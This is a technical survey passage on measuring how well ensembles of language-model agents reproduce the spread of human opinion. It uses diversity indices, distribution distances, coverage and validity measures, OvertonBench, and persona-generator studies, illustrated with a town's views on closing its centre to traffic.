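The human sample should be the same size as the group of agents, because small samples miss rare views. Twenty residents drawn at random from the town have an effective number of about 2.9 on average, less than the whole town's 3.13. The ratio of the agents' effective number to that of such samples is 1.1 for the mirror, 1.4 for the balanced ensemble and 0.7 for the two-camp ensemble. The identical samplers average 1.0, since 20 of their answers are statistically the same as those of 20 random residents. One can get a stable figure by averaging the effective number over many human samples, much as Nielsen and colleagues averaged over sets of 100 virus sequences.

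Comparing samples of equal size is less fair when the positions are open-ended. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) broke the responses of 27 language models on 155 topics into 70 million factual claims and computed the q = 1 Hill number of the distinct claims. They note that a sample large enough to exhaust a repetitive source may capture only part of a varied one, which understates the difference in their diversity. They therefore estimated how complete each sample was, mainly from the number of claims that occurred only once, and cut the samples down to equal completeness instead of equal size. On average, GPT-5, the most diverse model, had 2,621 effective claims per topic and a set of web search results had 3,110, a ratio of 0.84. They call this a lower bound on the gap because the search results were less complete than the models' samples. For a survey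 question with four options, 20 people are usually enough to find most of the positions, so the correction matters little.

When each agent stands for a country, the designer can calculate a human alpha from that country's survey respondents and compare alpha and beta separately. This would distinguish the two majority-answer agents from the human population, even though their total matches the human total exactly. When each agent stands for one person, the human data usually have the same single-answer problem as the agents, because most surveys record only one answer per person.

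### The right number of the wrong positions

The main objection to all these indices is that they ignore which positions are present. Suppose an ensemble has ten agents for "never", six for "on a few special days", three for "at weekends" and one for "every day". This reverses the town's distribution of opinion, but the effective number is still 3.13. If the agent for "every day" instead proposed banning cars from the whole county, which no resident supports, the Hill number would again stay the same. An index that accounts for similarity would change only if the county ban were closer to, or further from, the other positions than "every day" was. Friedman and Dieng accept this limitation for the Vendi score, which needs no reference data, and say that the score should be used alongside a separate measure of quality.

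The ratio addresses part of the objection. A ratio far from 1 is good evidence that the ensemble doesn't match the population, because matching distributions would have equal effective numbers. A ratio near 1 shows that the ensemble has about as many views as the population, but not that it has the same views, since the upside-down ensemble has the same ratio as the mirror.

Researchers can narrow the gap by counting only positions that appear in the reference. Wright and colleagues did this for topics tied to eight countries, keeping only claims that matched Wikipedia in English or in the local language. For five of the eight, the models' claims covered a significantly wider range of the English material than of the local material, a bias that was not visible in the overall score. Kirsten and colleagues go further and define diversity as coverage of a list of valid answers, which somebody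 has to draw up. Counting only matched positions would remove the county ban, but it would not affect the upside-down ensemble, because all four of its positions appear in the reference.

Beta can also detect the upside-down ensemble if we treat the residents and the ensemble as two equally weighted sites. It is 1 when their distributions are identical and 2 when they have no position in common. Beta is 1 for the mirror and 1.27 for the upside-down ensemble. Used this way, however, it compares two distributions instead of counting positions.

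## Matching the distribution of human answers

The upside-down ensemble holds the same four positions as the town's residents but gives them to the wrong numbers of agents. Distributional pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues define it, rules it out, since it requires the ensemble distribution to equal the human one:

P_E(y) = P_H(y) for every answer y

No real ensemble meets this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far apart the two distributions are. The result depends on the reference population behind P_H. It doesn't measure lasting differences between agents, since identical samplers match P_H as well as the mirror does. An ensemble that matches P_H perfectly also expresses harmful views as often as people hold them.

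### Four measures of the gap

Total variation distance is the share of the ensemble that would have to change its answer:

TV = ½ Σ_y |P_E(y) − P_H(y)|

Six of the balanced ensemble's 20 agents would have to switch, so its distance is 0.30.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the distributions as predictions:

KL(P_H ‖ P_E) = Σ_y P_H(y) log₂( P_H(y) / P_E(y) )

Suppose someone expects answers in the ensemble's proportions and then hears from the residents. The divergence is their average extra surprise, in bits, compared with someone who knew the residents' proportions. If residents give an answer that no agent gives, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The divergence also depends on direction. It is infinite from the population to the two-camp ensemble, but finite in the other direction, at 1.66 bits, because every position in the two camps is held by some residents.

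Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the division by zero by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P_E + P_H):

JS = ½ KL(P_E ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_H ‖ M)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. It equals the base-2 logarithm of the beta we get when we treat the residents and the ensemble as two sites, so the upside-down ensemble's beta of 1.27 corresponds to a divergence of 0.35. Some papers report the square root instead, which would be 0.31 rather than 0.09 for the balanced ensemble. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which quantity and which logarithm they use.

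Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers have to move. If there are m ordered positions and F(k) is the share of answers at positions 1 to k, the normalised distance is

W = (1/(m − 1)) Σ_k |F_E(k) − F_H(k)|

where k runs from 1 to m − 1. To match the town, 30 percent of the two-camp ensemble would have to move two steps and 15 percent one step. That averages 0.75 steps per agent, or 0.25 of the scale.

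The table applies all four measures. In the unanimous ensemble, every agent wants to close the centre at weekends.

| Ensemble | Total variation | KL from population (bits) | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Two-camp | 0.45 | infinite | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Upside-down | 0.60 | 1.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Unanimous | 0.70 | infinite | 0.49 | 0.25 |

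Only Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account. If five of the mirror's agents switch from "every day" to either "at weekends" or "never", the total variation distance is 0.25 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is 0.08 if they switch to "at weekends" and 0.25 if they switch to "never". Czolgowski and Iyasele give this as the reason for using it on agreement scales, where "strongly agree" is closer to "agree" than to "strongly disagree". The measure assumes that neighbouring answers are equally far apart. It makes no sense for unordered options, for which Williams and colleagues use total variation instead.

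Its weakness is that it can miss a lack of diversity. In the last row, the unanimous ensemble ties with the balanced one, although all its agents hold the same opinion, because that opinion lies near the middle of the town's and no agent has to move far. A designer who cares about diversity should therefore also report total variation or a measure of spread.

A distance can be small even when the agents miss a position entirely. If the mirror's only agent for "never" switches to "on a few special days", total variation is 0.05, Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.03 and Wasserstein distance is 0.02. These values indicate an excellent match, even though no agent now holds a view that one resident in twenty holds. Kullback–Leibler divergence detects the loss but exaggerates it, since it is infinite here, just as it is for the unanimous ensemble. Replacing the zeros with a small number doesn't help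 much, because the divergence then depends on the number chosen. The two-camp ensemble's divergence is 3.4 bits if each empty position gets a share of one in a thousand, and 7.9 bits if each gets one in a million. It is better to report a finite distance together with a list of the missing answers.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion on real data too. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared simulated and human security experts and found consistently better agreement under Jensen–Shannon divergence than under a chi-square score, which heavily penalises errors on rare answers.

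### What a small ensemble cannot match

Five equally weighted agents with fixed answers can produce only shares of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. In the town example, this keeps the total variation distance between the agents' answers and the residents' answers at 0.15 or more. Placing 3, 1, 1 and 0 agents at the four positions achieves this minimum, as does placing 2, 2, 1 and 0. Both arrangements leave out the 5 percent of residents who want the centre never to close. Giving those residents one agent would raise their share from 5 to 20 percent and the distance to at least 0.20.

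The problem shrinks as the ensemble grows. With four positions and N agents, the best arrangement is never more than 1/N from the population, so 50 agents can always get within 0.02. However, the ensemble must be large enough to represent rare positions. Eleven is the smallest number of agents for which every best arrangement assigns an agent to "never".

The designer can avoid this limit on a single question by weighting the agents unequally. Four agents, one at each position, match the town exactly if their weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. But the same weights must apply to every question. If 40 percent of residents say yes to another question, the closest these four agents can get is 35 or 45 percent. The designer can instead let each agent give a distribution of answers, which works for a survey but not for a vote in which each agent must choose one answer.

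Small groups of people have the same difficulty. A random group of five residents is, on average, 0.29 from the town's distribution, and a group of twenty is 0.13 from it, so almost no real panel of twenty could match the mirror's perfect score.

### How much of the gap is sampling error

The human distribution usually comes from a sample as well, so an ensemble should not have to reach a distance of zero. Even a random sample of 1,000 residents would be about 0.02 from the whole town on average. Researchers estimate this sampling error with a split-half baseline. They randomly divide the respondents into two halves, measure the distance between the halves, and repeat this many times. If the ensemble is no further from the respondents than the two halves are from each other, researchers can't use the data to distinguish it from another group of people.

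In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) applied this method to 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured belief in a just world, in which people get what they deserve. The other compared gut feelings about African-Americans and European-Americans. He simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much demographic information it received and how he presented the questions. The human baseline comes from 2,000 random splits.

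| Scale | Wasserstein distance between human halves | Mean distance of simulations from people | Middle 95% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just world | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The average simulation differed from the human answers by clearly more than sampling error would explain, though the best ones did not. Set-ups that did well on one scale didn't reliably do well on the other (correlation 0.12). A researcher who tries many set-ups and reports only the best could therefore claim a match that would disappear on a different questionnaire.

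The split-half baseline is also somewhat lenient because smaller samples vary more. Two halves of about 42 people are roughly 1.4 times as far apart as two full samples of 85 would be. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents, recommends a second human sample of the same size as the synthetic one, which removes this problem but costs more.

### Subgroup errors that cancel

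A model can match the overall distribution of answers perfectly and still make large errors in every subgroup. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups give an answer with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model swaps the two probabilities. The total variation distance is then 0 for the whole population but 0.6 within each group.

This can happen because, for all four measures, the overall distance is never larger than the weighted average of the subgroup distances, provided each subgroup has the same weight in both distributions. When the subgroups are combined, a surplus in one can cancel a deficit in another. If the overall match is poor, at least one subgroup must therefore match poorly too, but every subgroup can match poorly even when the overall match is good.

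Fine-tuning can move a model's largest errors from one subgroup to another even as its average error falls. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three open models with 63 demographic profiles in the United States, Poland and China, each defined by country, sex, age and education. They then retrained the models on the five profiles with the largest errors. For the Polish model Bielik, misalignment fell by 16.8 percent and all five profiles improved, but the largest errors shifted from Americans to elderly Chinese people.

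Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting subgroup results next to the overall one. An average over all answers mainly reflects large groups, an average over groups counts each group equally, and the worst group's score shows a failure concentrated in one group. But small subgroups need their own sampling baseline. Fifty people drawn at random from the town would differ from it by about 0.09 through chance alone, and a designer could easily mistake that difference for a distinctive culture.

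### Answers that go together

A group of agents can match the human answers to each question but combine those answers differently from real people. Suppose half of a population supports higher taxes, and the same half supports more public housing. An ensemble can match both questions even if its agents' two answers are independent of each other. Only a quarter of its agents would then support both measures, compared with half of the people. The total variation distance is 0 on each question but 0.5 over the four combinations of answers.

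Statisticians call the distribution of answers to one question a marginal distribution, and the distribution of combinations of answers to several questions a joint distribution. Comparing joint distributions directly soon becomes impossible as questions are added, since ten questions with four options each have more than a million possible combinations. Researchers usually compare the correlations between answers to pairs of questions instead.

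Williams and colleagues did this in January 2026 for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They prompted Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, to answer as a member of each group, and compared this with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model fine-tuned on Reddit posts by people from those groups. Each version answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times. For most groups, the fine-tuned versions matched human answers to single questions better than the persona prompts did.

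To compare the correlations, the researchers averaged each group's answers to every question with ordered options. For each pair of questions, they calculated how strongly these averages correlated across the ten groups, once for people and once for each simulation. They then correlated the human and simulated results to measure how similar the patterns were.

| Compared with the human pattern | Similarity of pattern | Typical error in a correlation |
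|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Human split-half baseline | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Both the fine-tuned versions and the persona prompts did slightly better than shuffled data and far worse than a second set of people. The fine-tuned versions did better than the persona prompts on single questions but worse on the pattern of correlations. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, similarity fell to −0.018 for the fine-tuned versions and rose to 0.240 for the persona prompts.

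These correlations describe groups, not individuals. A simulation that exactly matched each group's distribution of answers to every question would also match the group averages, so it would score perfectly even if it picked each simulated person's answers independently. The researchers sampled every answer independently, so they had no simulated individuals to examine. The result shows that the models misplaced the groups relative to one another, but not whether a model could produce simulated people whose answers are coherent. It also comes from one small model.

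*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) shows that a correlation score can easily mislead. The paper describes a generator, fitted to World Values Survey data, that draws the answer to each question independently. On an aggregate correlation measure, the generator scored about as well as one half of the human data did when compared with the other half. The paper argues for comparing each respondent's full set of answers, which would show whether the simulated people are spread out in the same way as the real ones.

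Simulations can make the correlations between answers too strong or too weak. *Probable but Not Valid* suggests that human answers correlate partly because people differ in ways that a demographic profile does not record. Two nurses of the same age and income, for instance, may differ in how religious they are, which affects their answers to many questions. If agents receive only the profile and answer each question separately, their answers will lack the correlations that these unrecorded differences produce.

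A model may also simulate people whose answers are too consistent. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues in which simulated respondents showed too strong a link between believing misinformation and intending to share it. The paper concludes that evaluators should count it as a failure when simulated answers have a cleaner structure than human ones. *Probable but Not Valid* adds that the pattern of correlations can match the human pattern even when every correlation is too strong, so researchers should also report the size of the correlations.

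Small human samples make these checks unreliable. In Cummins's human data, the correlation between the two scales was 0.26, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.45. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, and raising one model's temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed its result from 0.24 to −0.18. The simulations' median error was still only 0.26, almost the same as the 0.24 between halves of the human sample. The two errors are similar mostly because a correlation estimated from 42 people is so imprecise.

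Language models may be little better than ordinary statistics at matching the distribution of human answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a Gaussian copula did as well as the best simulated respondents. A copula is a statistical method for generating answers with the right distribution for each question and the right correlations between pairs of questions. It needs existing human data on those questions, so it can't replace a model that has to predict answers to new ones.

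### Answering as people or estimating percentages

Results on simulated populations conflict partly because researchers test two different tasks. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulation, where a model answers as one person at a time, from estimation, where it states what percentage of people would give each answer. The study used 59 questions on economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey in the United States, and tested the models on the whole population and on six groups, including Democrats and Protestants.

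They compared three base models, trained only to continue text, with post-trained versions. When emulating, the models gave free-text interview answers, and another model assigned each answer to one of the survey's four options. The table gives the average total variation distances.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
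| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Assuming that all four options are equally popular gives a distance of 0.271. As emulators, the post-trained models did much worse than this baseline, while the base models did about as well, beating it in 11 of 21 comparisons. On Wasserstein distance, the base models beat it in 20 of 21, so their misplaced answers tended to fall near the right ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the only frontier model in the test, had a distance of 0.142 on estimation. Its developer has not released a base version, so outsiders cannot check whether the same contrast between base and post-trained models holds for it.

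The post-trained models' interviews were also repetitive. Their wording overlapped 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' did, even though the researchers set a high temperature to encourage variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured a similar loss of variety in versions of Olmo 3. This may be because post-training gives a model one settled character, the helpful assistant, who then plays every respondent. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes all output less random, and the experiment doesn't test one against the other.

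The base models shrank differences between groups to about 70 percent of their human size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The doubling fits Chae and colleagues' finding that prompted models exaggerate differences between countries. So a post-trained ensemble can have too little disagreement within each group and too much between groups, and the two errors may partly cancel in the overall spread.

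For a simulated survey, the designer could ask a post-trained model for percentages and draw the agents' answers from them. That would probably improve P_E, but it wouldn't give the agents reasons for their answers, which they would need in a deliberation. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore recommend base models for generating respondents and post-trained models for predicting distributions. Their advice is provisional because they compared pairs of base and post-trained models with at most 32 billion parameters, using questions on one topic in one country and human answers from 2019.

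### Does adding agents help?

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, averaged the estimates of 30 Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents for each demographic group. Each agent gave a percentage for each answer. The total variation distances ranged from 0.13 to 0.36 across five American surveys and several ways of writing the personas. Distances tended to be larger on surveys with more answer options, which explains part of that range. Figures from different surveys are therefore hard to compare without a baseline, such as equal shares for every answer.

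Lee and colleagues built some detailed personas from people's film reviews and shopping histories, but these rarely did better than a single line such as "You are male", partly because the model often assigned a persona to the wrong demographic group. Personas based on people's earlier answers to the same survey worked much better, though a designer who has those answers already has much of the data that the simulation was meant to supply.

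In a pilot test, accuracy hardly improved beyond 30 agents. We should expect this if the agents share a backbone model and its mistakes. Averaging reduces errors that differ from agent to agent, just as a larger sample reduces chance errors in a survey, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the agents share, however many there are.

### Is the average wrong, or the spread?

A distribution can have the wrong average, the wrong spread, or both. On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance is always at least as large as the difference between the averages. The average position is 1.75 in the town and 2.5 in the balanced ensemble, and this difference of 0.75 steps accounts for all of the ensemble's distance from the town. The unanimous ensemble is also 0.75 steps from the town, but its average is 2, so only a third of its distance comes from the average and the rest reflects the missing spread.

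Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) made a similar comparison in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, using nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. They tested 11 older language models tuned to follow instructions. The models often reproduced the direction of an experimental effect, and the best did so in most experiments. But the distributions of their decisions differed substantially from the human ones. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, differences in spread accounted for over 70 percent of the Wasserstein distance in four experiments. Errors in the average accounted for most of it in two others, and the rest were mixed.

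Asking the model to explain its reasoning first often brought its average answer closer to the human average but did little to bring the spread closer. In one stock-ordering task, people ordered a wide range of quantities, while four of the strongest models mostly chose a few. The decisions in these experiments have a best answer that can be calculated, which may encourage more uniform answers than questions about values do.

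*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found the same narrowness in data from social science experiments. For 92.4 percent of the outcomes, the model's answers varied less than people's did, and the median standard deviation was about half the human one. For 28 outcomes, the model predicted the same answer for everyone. But the model was predicting how particular individuals would answer, and a good predictor that knows little about a person will guess near the average. A group built from such predictions would be too uniform even if each guess were the best available.

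Simulated answers can vary too much as well as too little. In Williams and colleagues' study, persona prompts reduced the variance of the answers, but the fine-tuned versions often varied more than the people in the group did. Increasing the variance of every simulation would have made those versions worse.

Models can make these errors even when their averages are accurate. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a 2010 Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. The experiment's data had never been public, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models reproduced differences between the experimental conditions fairly well. But none came closer to the human distributions of the number of packs bought than a baseline that used the pooled human distribution for every condition. Some models with accurate averages did worse than this baseline.

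*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites two more encouraging results. The first comes from a method that converts free-text reactions into ratings by their similarity to reference statements. In 57 surveys on personal-care products, it ranked people's intention to buy about 90 percent as reliably as asking people again, and the distributions of ratings looked realistic. PyMC Labs developed the method with Colgate-Palmolive, so independent tests would be useful, and wanting to buy a personal-care product is rather different from holding a moral view. The second result comes from a test on the European Social Survey, in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. That is a large improvement, but it concerns averages, which give little information about disagreement within each country.

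*Probable but Not Valid* reports that some newer models reproduced survey data less well than their predecessors. It suggests that post-training may favour moderate answers, although it did not test this. A team that upgrades its underlying model should therefore repeat the comparison with human data before using the ensemble again.

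## Covering the range of human positions

Product testers and organisers of deliberations care more about including every view than about getting the proportions right. Covering every view is Overton pluralism applied to a group. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines the term as a condition on a set of responses, which must together contain every reasonable answer. For a group of agents, the set combines all the agents' responses, so twenty agents can meet the condition even if each holds only one view.

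### Coverage and validity

Let H be the set of positions that people in the reference population hold and E the set that the agents express. With bars for the number of positions in a set,

coverage = |E ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |E ∩ H| / |E|

Coverage is the share of the population's positions that at least one agent expresses. Validity is the share of the agents' positions that someone in the population holds. A looser version of H, the set of human positions, also includes positions that people accept as reasonable but don't hold. Using it requires choosing who decides what is reasonable.

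Coverage can also count people instead of positions. The two-camp ensemble covers 50 percent of the town's positions, two of the four, but 55 percent of residents hold one of those two. The table also includes a group of twenty brainstormers, agents who each make a different proposal. Four of their proposals match the residents' positions, and no resident supports the other sixteen.

| Ensemble | Coverage, positions equal | Coverage, weighted by supporters | Validity |
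|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, balanced or upside-down | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-camp | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| Unanimous | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| Brainstormers | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Coverage alone does not penalize invented views, because adding a position can never lower it. The brainstormers get the same coverage score as the mirror, even though residents hold only one in five of the views they propose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for evidence of validity to support any claim of Overton pluralism. Validity alone does not penalize missing views, so the unanimous ensemble gets a perfect score for repeating one safe opinion.

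Both measures are easy to satisfy on a multiple-choice question. Agents can only pick from the listed options, and if there are four options, twenty agents who answer at random will cover them all about 99 percent of the time. The measures matter more for free text and for combinations of answers, where agents can easily express something that nobody believes.

The choice between equal and weighted counting depends partly on how confidently we can divide the positions. If we split "never" into "never, because of the shops" and "never, because of disabled drivers", and the two-camp ensemble expresses both, its equal-count coverage rises from 2/4 to 3/5, while its weighted coverage stays at 55 percent. But weighted coverage can be high even when minority views are missing. Two agents, one for "every day" and one for "at weekends", reach 80 percent without either of the rarer views. For a deliberation,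 where a missing objection can spoil the result, it makes more sense to count positions equally and list the missing ones.

### How many agents a rare view needs

Suppose a share p of the population holds a view, and each agent's position is a random draw from the population. One agent misses the view with probability 1 − p. All N agents miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one agent holds it is

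1 − (1 − p)^N

| Share holding the view | Chance with 5 agents | Chance with 20 agents | Agents needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 15% | 56% | 96% | 19 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |

For rare views, the number needed is roughly 3/p. The expected coverage is the average of the chances that each of the town's four positions is represented. On average, five random residents express 65 percent of the positions, and 83 percent of the town shares a position with at least one of them.

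A designer who knows the positions can assign one to each agent, so four agents cover the town. Coverage gets harder when the same agents must answer many questions. If ten questions each have a view held by 5 percent of people, and these views are unrelated, an ensemble needs 103 randomly chosen agents for a 95 percent chance of including all ten views.

The formula also underestimates how many language model agents are needed, because their views aren't sampled from the human distribution. If 5 percent of people hold a view but the backbone model expresses it only 1 percent of the time, the designer needs 299 agents instead of 59. If the model never expresses the view unprompted, no number of agents is enough.

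### OvertonBench

To measure which positions free-text responses cover, someone has to decide what the positions are and whether each response expresses them. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) leave both decisions largely to the people who hold the views. For their benchmark, OvertonBench, they recruited a politically and demographically representative sample of 1,208 Americans and gave each participant three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were about political issues such as gun control, and 45 were about broader values, including family, work and religion. Participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

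An algorithm then grouped the participants who had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if that group rates the response at least 4 on average. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

| | Viewpoints equal | Weighted by supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
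| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest viewpoint) |
| All eight models pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Seven of the eight models had lower weighted scores than a response that satisfied only the largest group on each question. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, scoring 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted, and the other seven models covered none.

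Counting every viewpoint equally makes the score depend heavily on tiny groups. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm found an average of 9.6 viewpoints on the political questions and 7.1 on the others. On the question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints and scored 0.50, but those four groups together made up only 6.8 percent of the participants, or about four people. One person's generous rating can therefore be enough for a model to be counted as covering another viewpoint.

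The results also vary with the topic. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on the other questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. All eight models are at least a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them, though only on the 15 political questions. The model received a participant's written view and some of their ratings of other responses, then predicted the missing rating. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, barely better than the 0.70 error from simply averaging the participant's other seven ratings.

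They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores of the models, but this overstates the judge's accuracy because each test replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept those of the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moves from seventh place to first; without it, the correlation is 0.68. A developer might use the judge to notice a large change between two versions of a model, but it isn't accurate enough to rank models that score within a few points of one another.

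*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) raises a different objection, that the OvertonScore always improves as a response includes more perspectives, even though one group's view may put off another group and long responses are harder to read. The objection holds for the formula but less so for the human ratings, because participants rate the whole response and can mark it down for whatever else it contains.

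Rewording the question can remove that check. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the benchmark in which the automated judge looks for a user's view somewhere in a response with many perspectives. The original question is whether the response represents that user. A response that lists six opposing views would probably score higher under the new wording, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

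### Coverage without human raters

Another approach is to compare what models write with what people have already written. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, used book reviews from Goodreads. For each book, they sorted the sentences of 1,000 human reviews into clusters of similar remarks, which they call aspects. One cluster, for instance, contained remarks about how long the author takes to write a book. They then grouped the reviews into five perspectives, based on the mix of aspects each review mentions, and checked which aspects and perspectives appeared in reviews written by language models.

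| Reviews | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 41.4% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, personas | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 63.8% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, personas | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5, plain prompt | 71.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5, personas | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Other human reviews | not reported | 97.6% |

When Gemini wrote each review as a different persona, its reviews included nearly every kind of remark that people make, but combined them in the same few ways. An evaluator who checked only which topics appeared would have found almost nothing missing. Part of the difference in combinations may come from length, since some human reviews are a single sentence about one aspect and model reviews rarely are. Majer and colleagues also discard sentences that fit no cluster, so their measure doesn't penalize a model for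 inventing opinions.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measures validity as well as coverage. It converts every text into a point, so that similar texts lie close together, and draws a boundary of fixed radius around each human response. A human response is covered if a model's response falls inside its boundary. Its measure of validity is the in-boundary rate, the share of the model's responses that fall inside at least one boundary.

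The paper illustrates this with uses for a rope. Four people suggest one use each, which are lassoing cattle, lassoing cows, making a swing and wearing the rope as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model covers three of the four human responses, and two of its three suggestions are in bounds. Both lasso answers count towards coverage, so this measure resembles weighted coverage, in which popular ideas count for more.

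The table gives averages over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The human rows come from a second group of people, equal in size to the set of model responses.

| | Uses for objects | Unrelated words | Harry Potter fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models | 35% | 39% | 47% |
| Coverage, people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| In-boundary rate, models | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| In-boundary rate, people | 90% | 93% | 90% |

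About one human response in ten is unusual enough to fall outside the range of the others. The models scored higher than people on validity because they mostly avoided such responses, but they fell furthest behind people at the edges of the human range. The human validity rate is therefore a better target for an ensemble than a perfect score.

In Yang and colleagues' study of creative tasks, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage on the object task from 21 to 50 percent and lowered the in-boundary rate from 97 to 92 percent. When the output of several models was pooled, each added model increased coverage by less, and the pool never reached the coverage of the human sample, even though it contained more responses. The method would also apply to moral or political views, although the figures may not.

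### From one response to many agents

OvertonBench scores one response at a time, so applying it to an ensemble requires a new rule. The obvious rule is to count a viewpoint as covered if its holders rate at least one agent's answer 4 or higher on average. The pooled figure in the table of scores is already calculated this way. It shows that eight agents without personas, each on a different backbone, together cover 69 percent of the viewpoints.

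Under this rule, a larger ensemble is more likely to cover a viewpoint by chance. Suppose a viewpoint belongs to one participant, who has a 30 percent chance of giving any single response a 4 or 5. If the ratings are independent, the chance that at least one of eight responses covers the viewpoint is 94 percent. Some of the rise from 0.39 to 0.69 may be due to this effect. A fairer comparison would also show participants the same number of answers by other people and score both sets by the same rule.

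An ensemble can also reach full coverage without any diversity between its agents. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-trained models seem less varied partly because one of their responses combines information that a base model would spread over several. Twenty copies of an agent that explains all four positions would cover everything the town's residents think, but might all vote the same way if they had to vote. The evaluator should therefore ask each agent to commit to one position before measuring coverage.

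Agents in an ensemble often share instructions, too. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's comments into claims and checks how many of those claims a model's response includes. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, because the model shifted towards it. If the shared instructions reveal a designer's opinion, they could narrow every agent's answers, and adding agents would not help.

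### Persona Generators

*Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind paper, aims to build ensembles that cover the range of human positions. It argues that rare users cause many of a product's worst failures, and that a test population in realistic proportions contains too few of them.

The researchers evolved a program to write the personas instead of writing them directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro first produced 50 questionnaires on topics ranging from unemployment caused by AI in 2035 to trust during the Salem witch trials. Each questionnaire measures people on typically two or three axes, such as trust in institutions. Given the topic and the axes, the program plans the group as a whole, choosing each persona's position on every axis, and then expands each plan into a full description. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, plays the personas and answers the questions on five-point scales, with its memory reset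 after each question. A persona's average answers on each axis give its position in a space of possible attitudes.

The researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the program. This system has a language model repeatedly edit code and keeps the versions that score best. It ran for 500 rounds and scored groups of 25 personas on six metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of 10,000 random points in the space that lie near at least one persona |
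| Convex hull volume | Size of the smallest convex shape that contains every persona |
| Average distance | How far apart two personas are on average |
| Minimum distance | How far apart the two most similar personas are |
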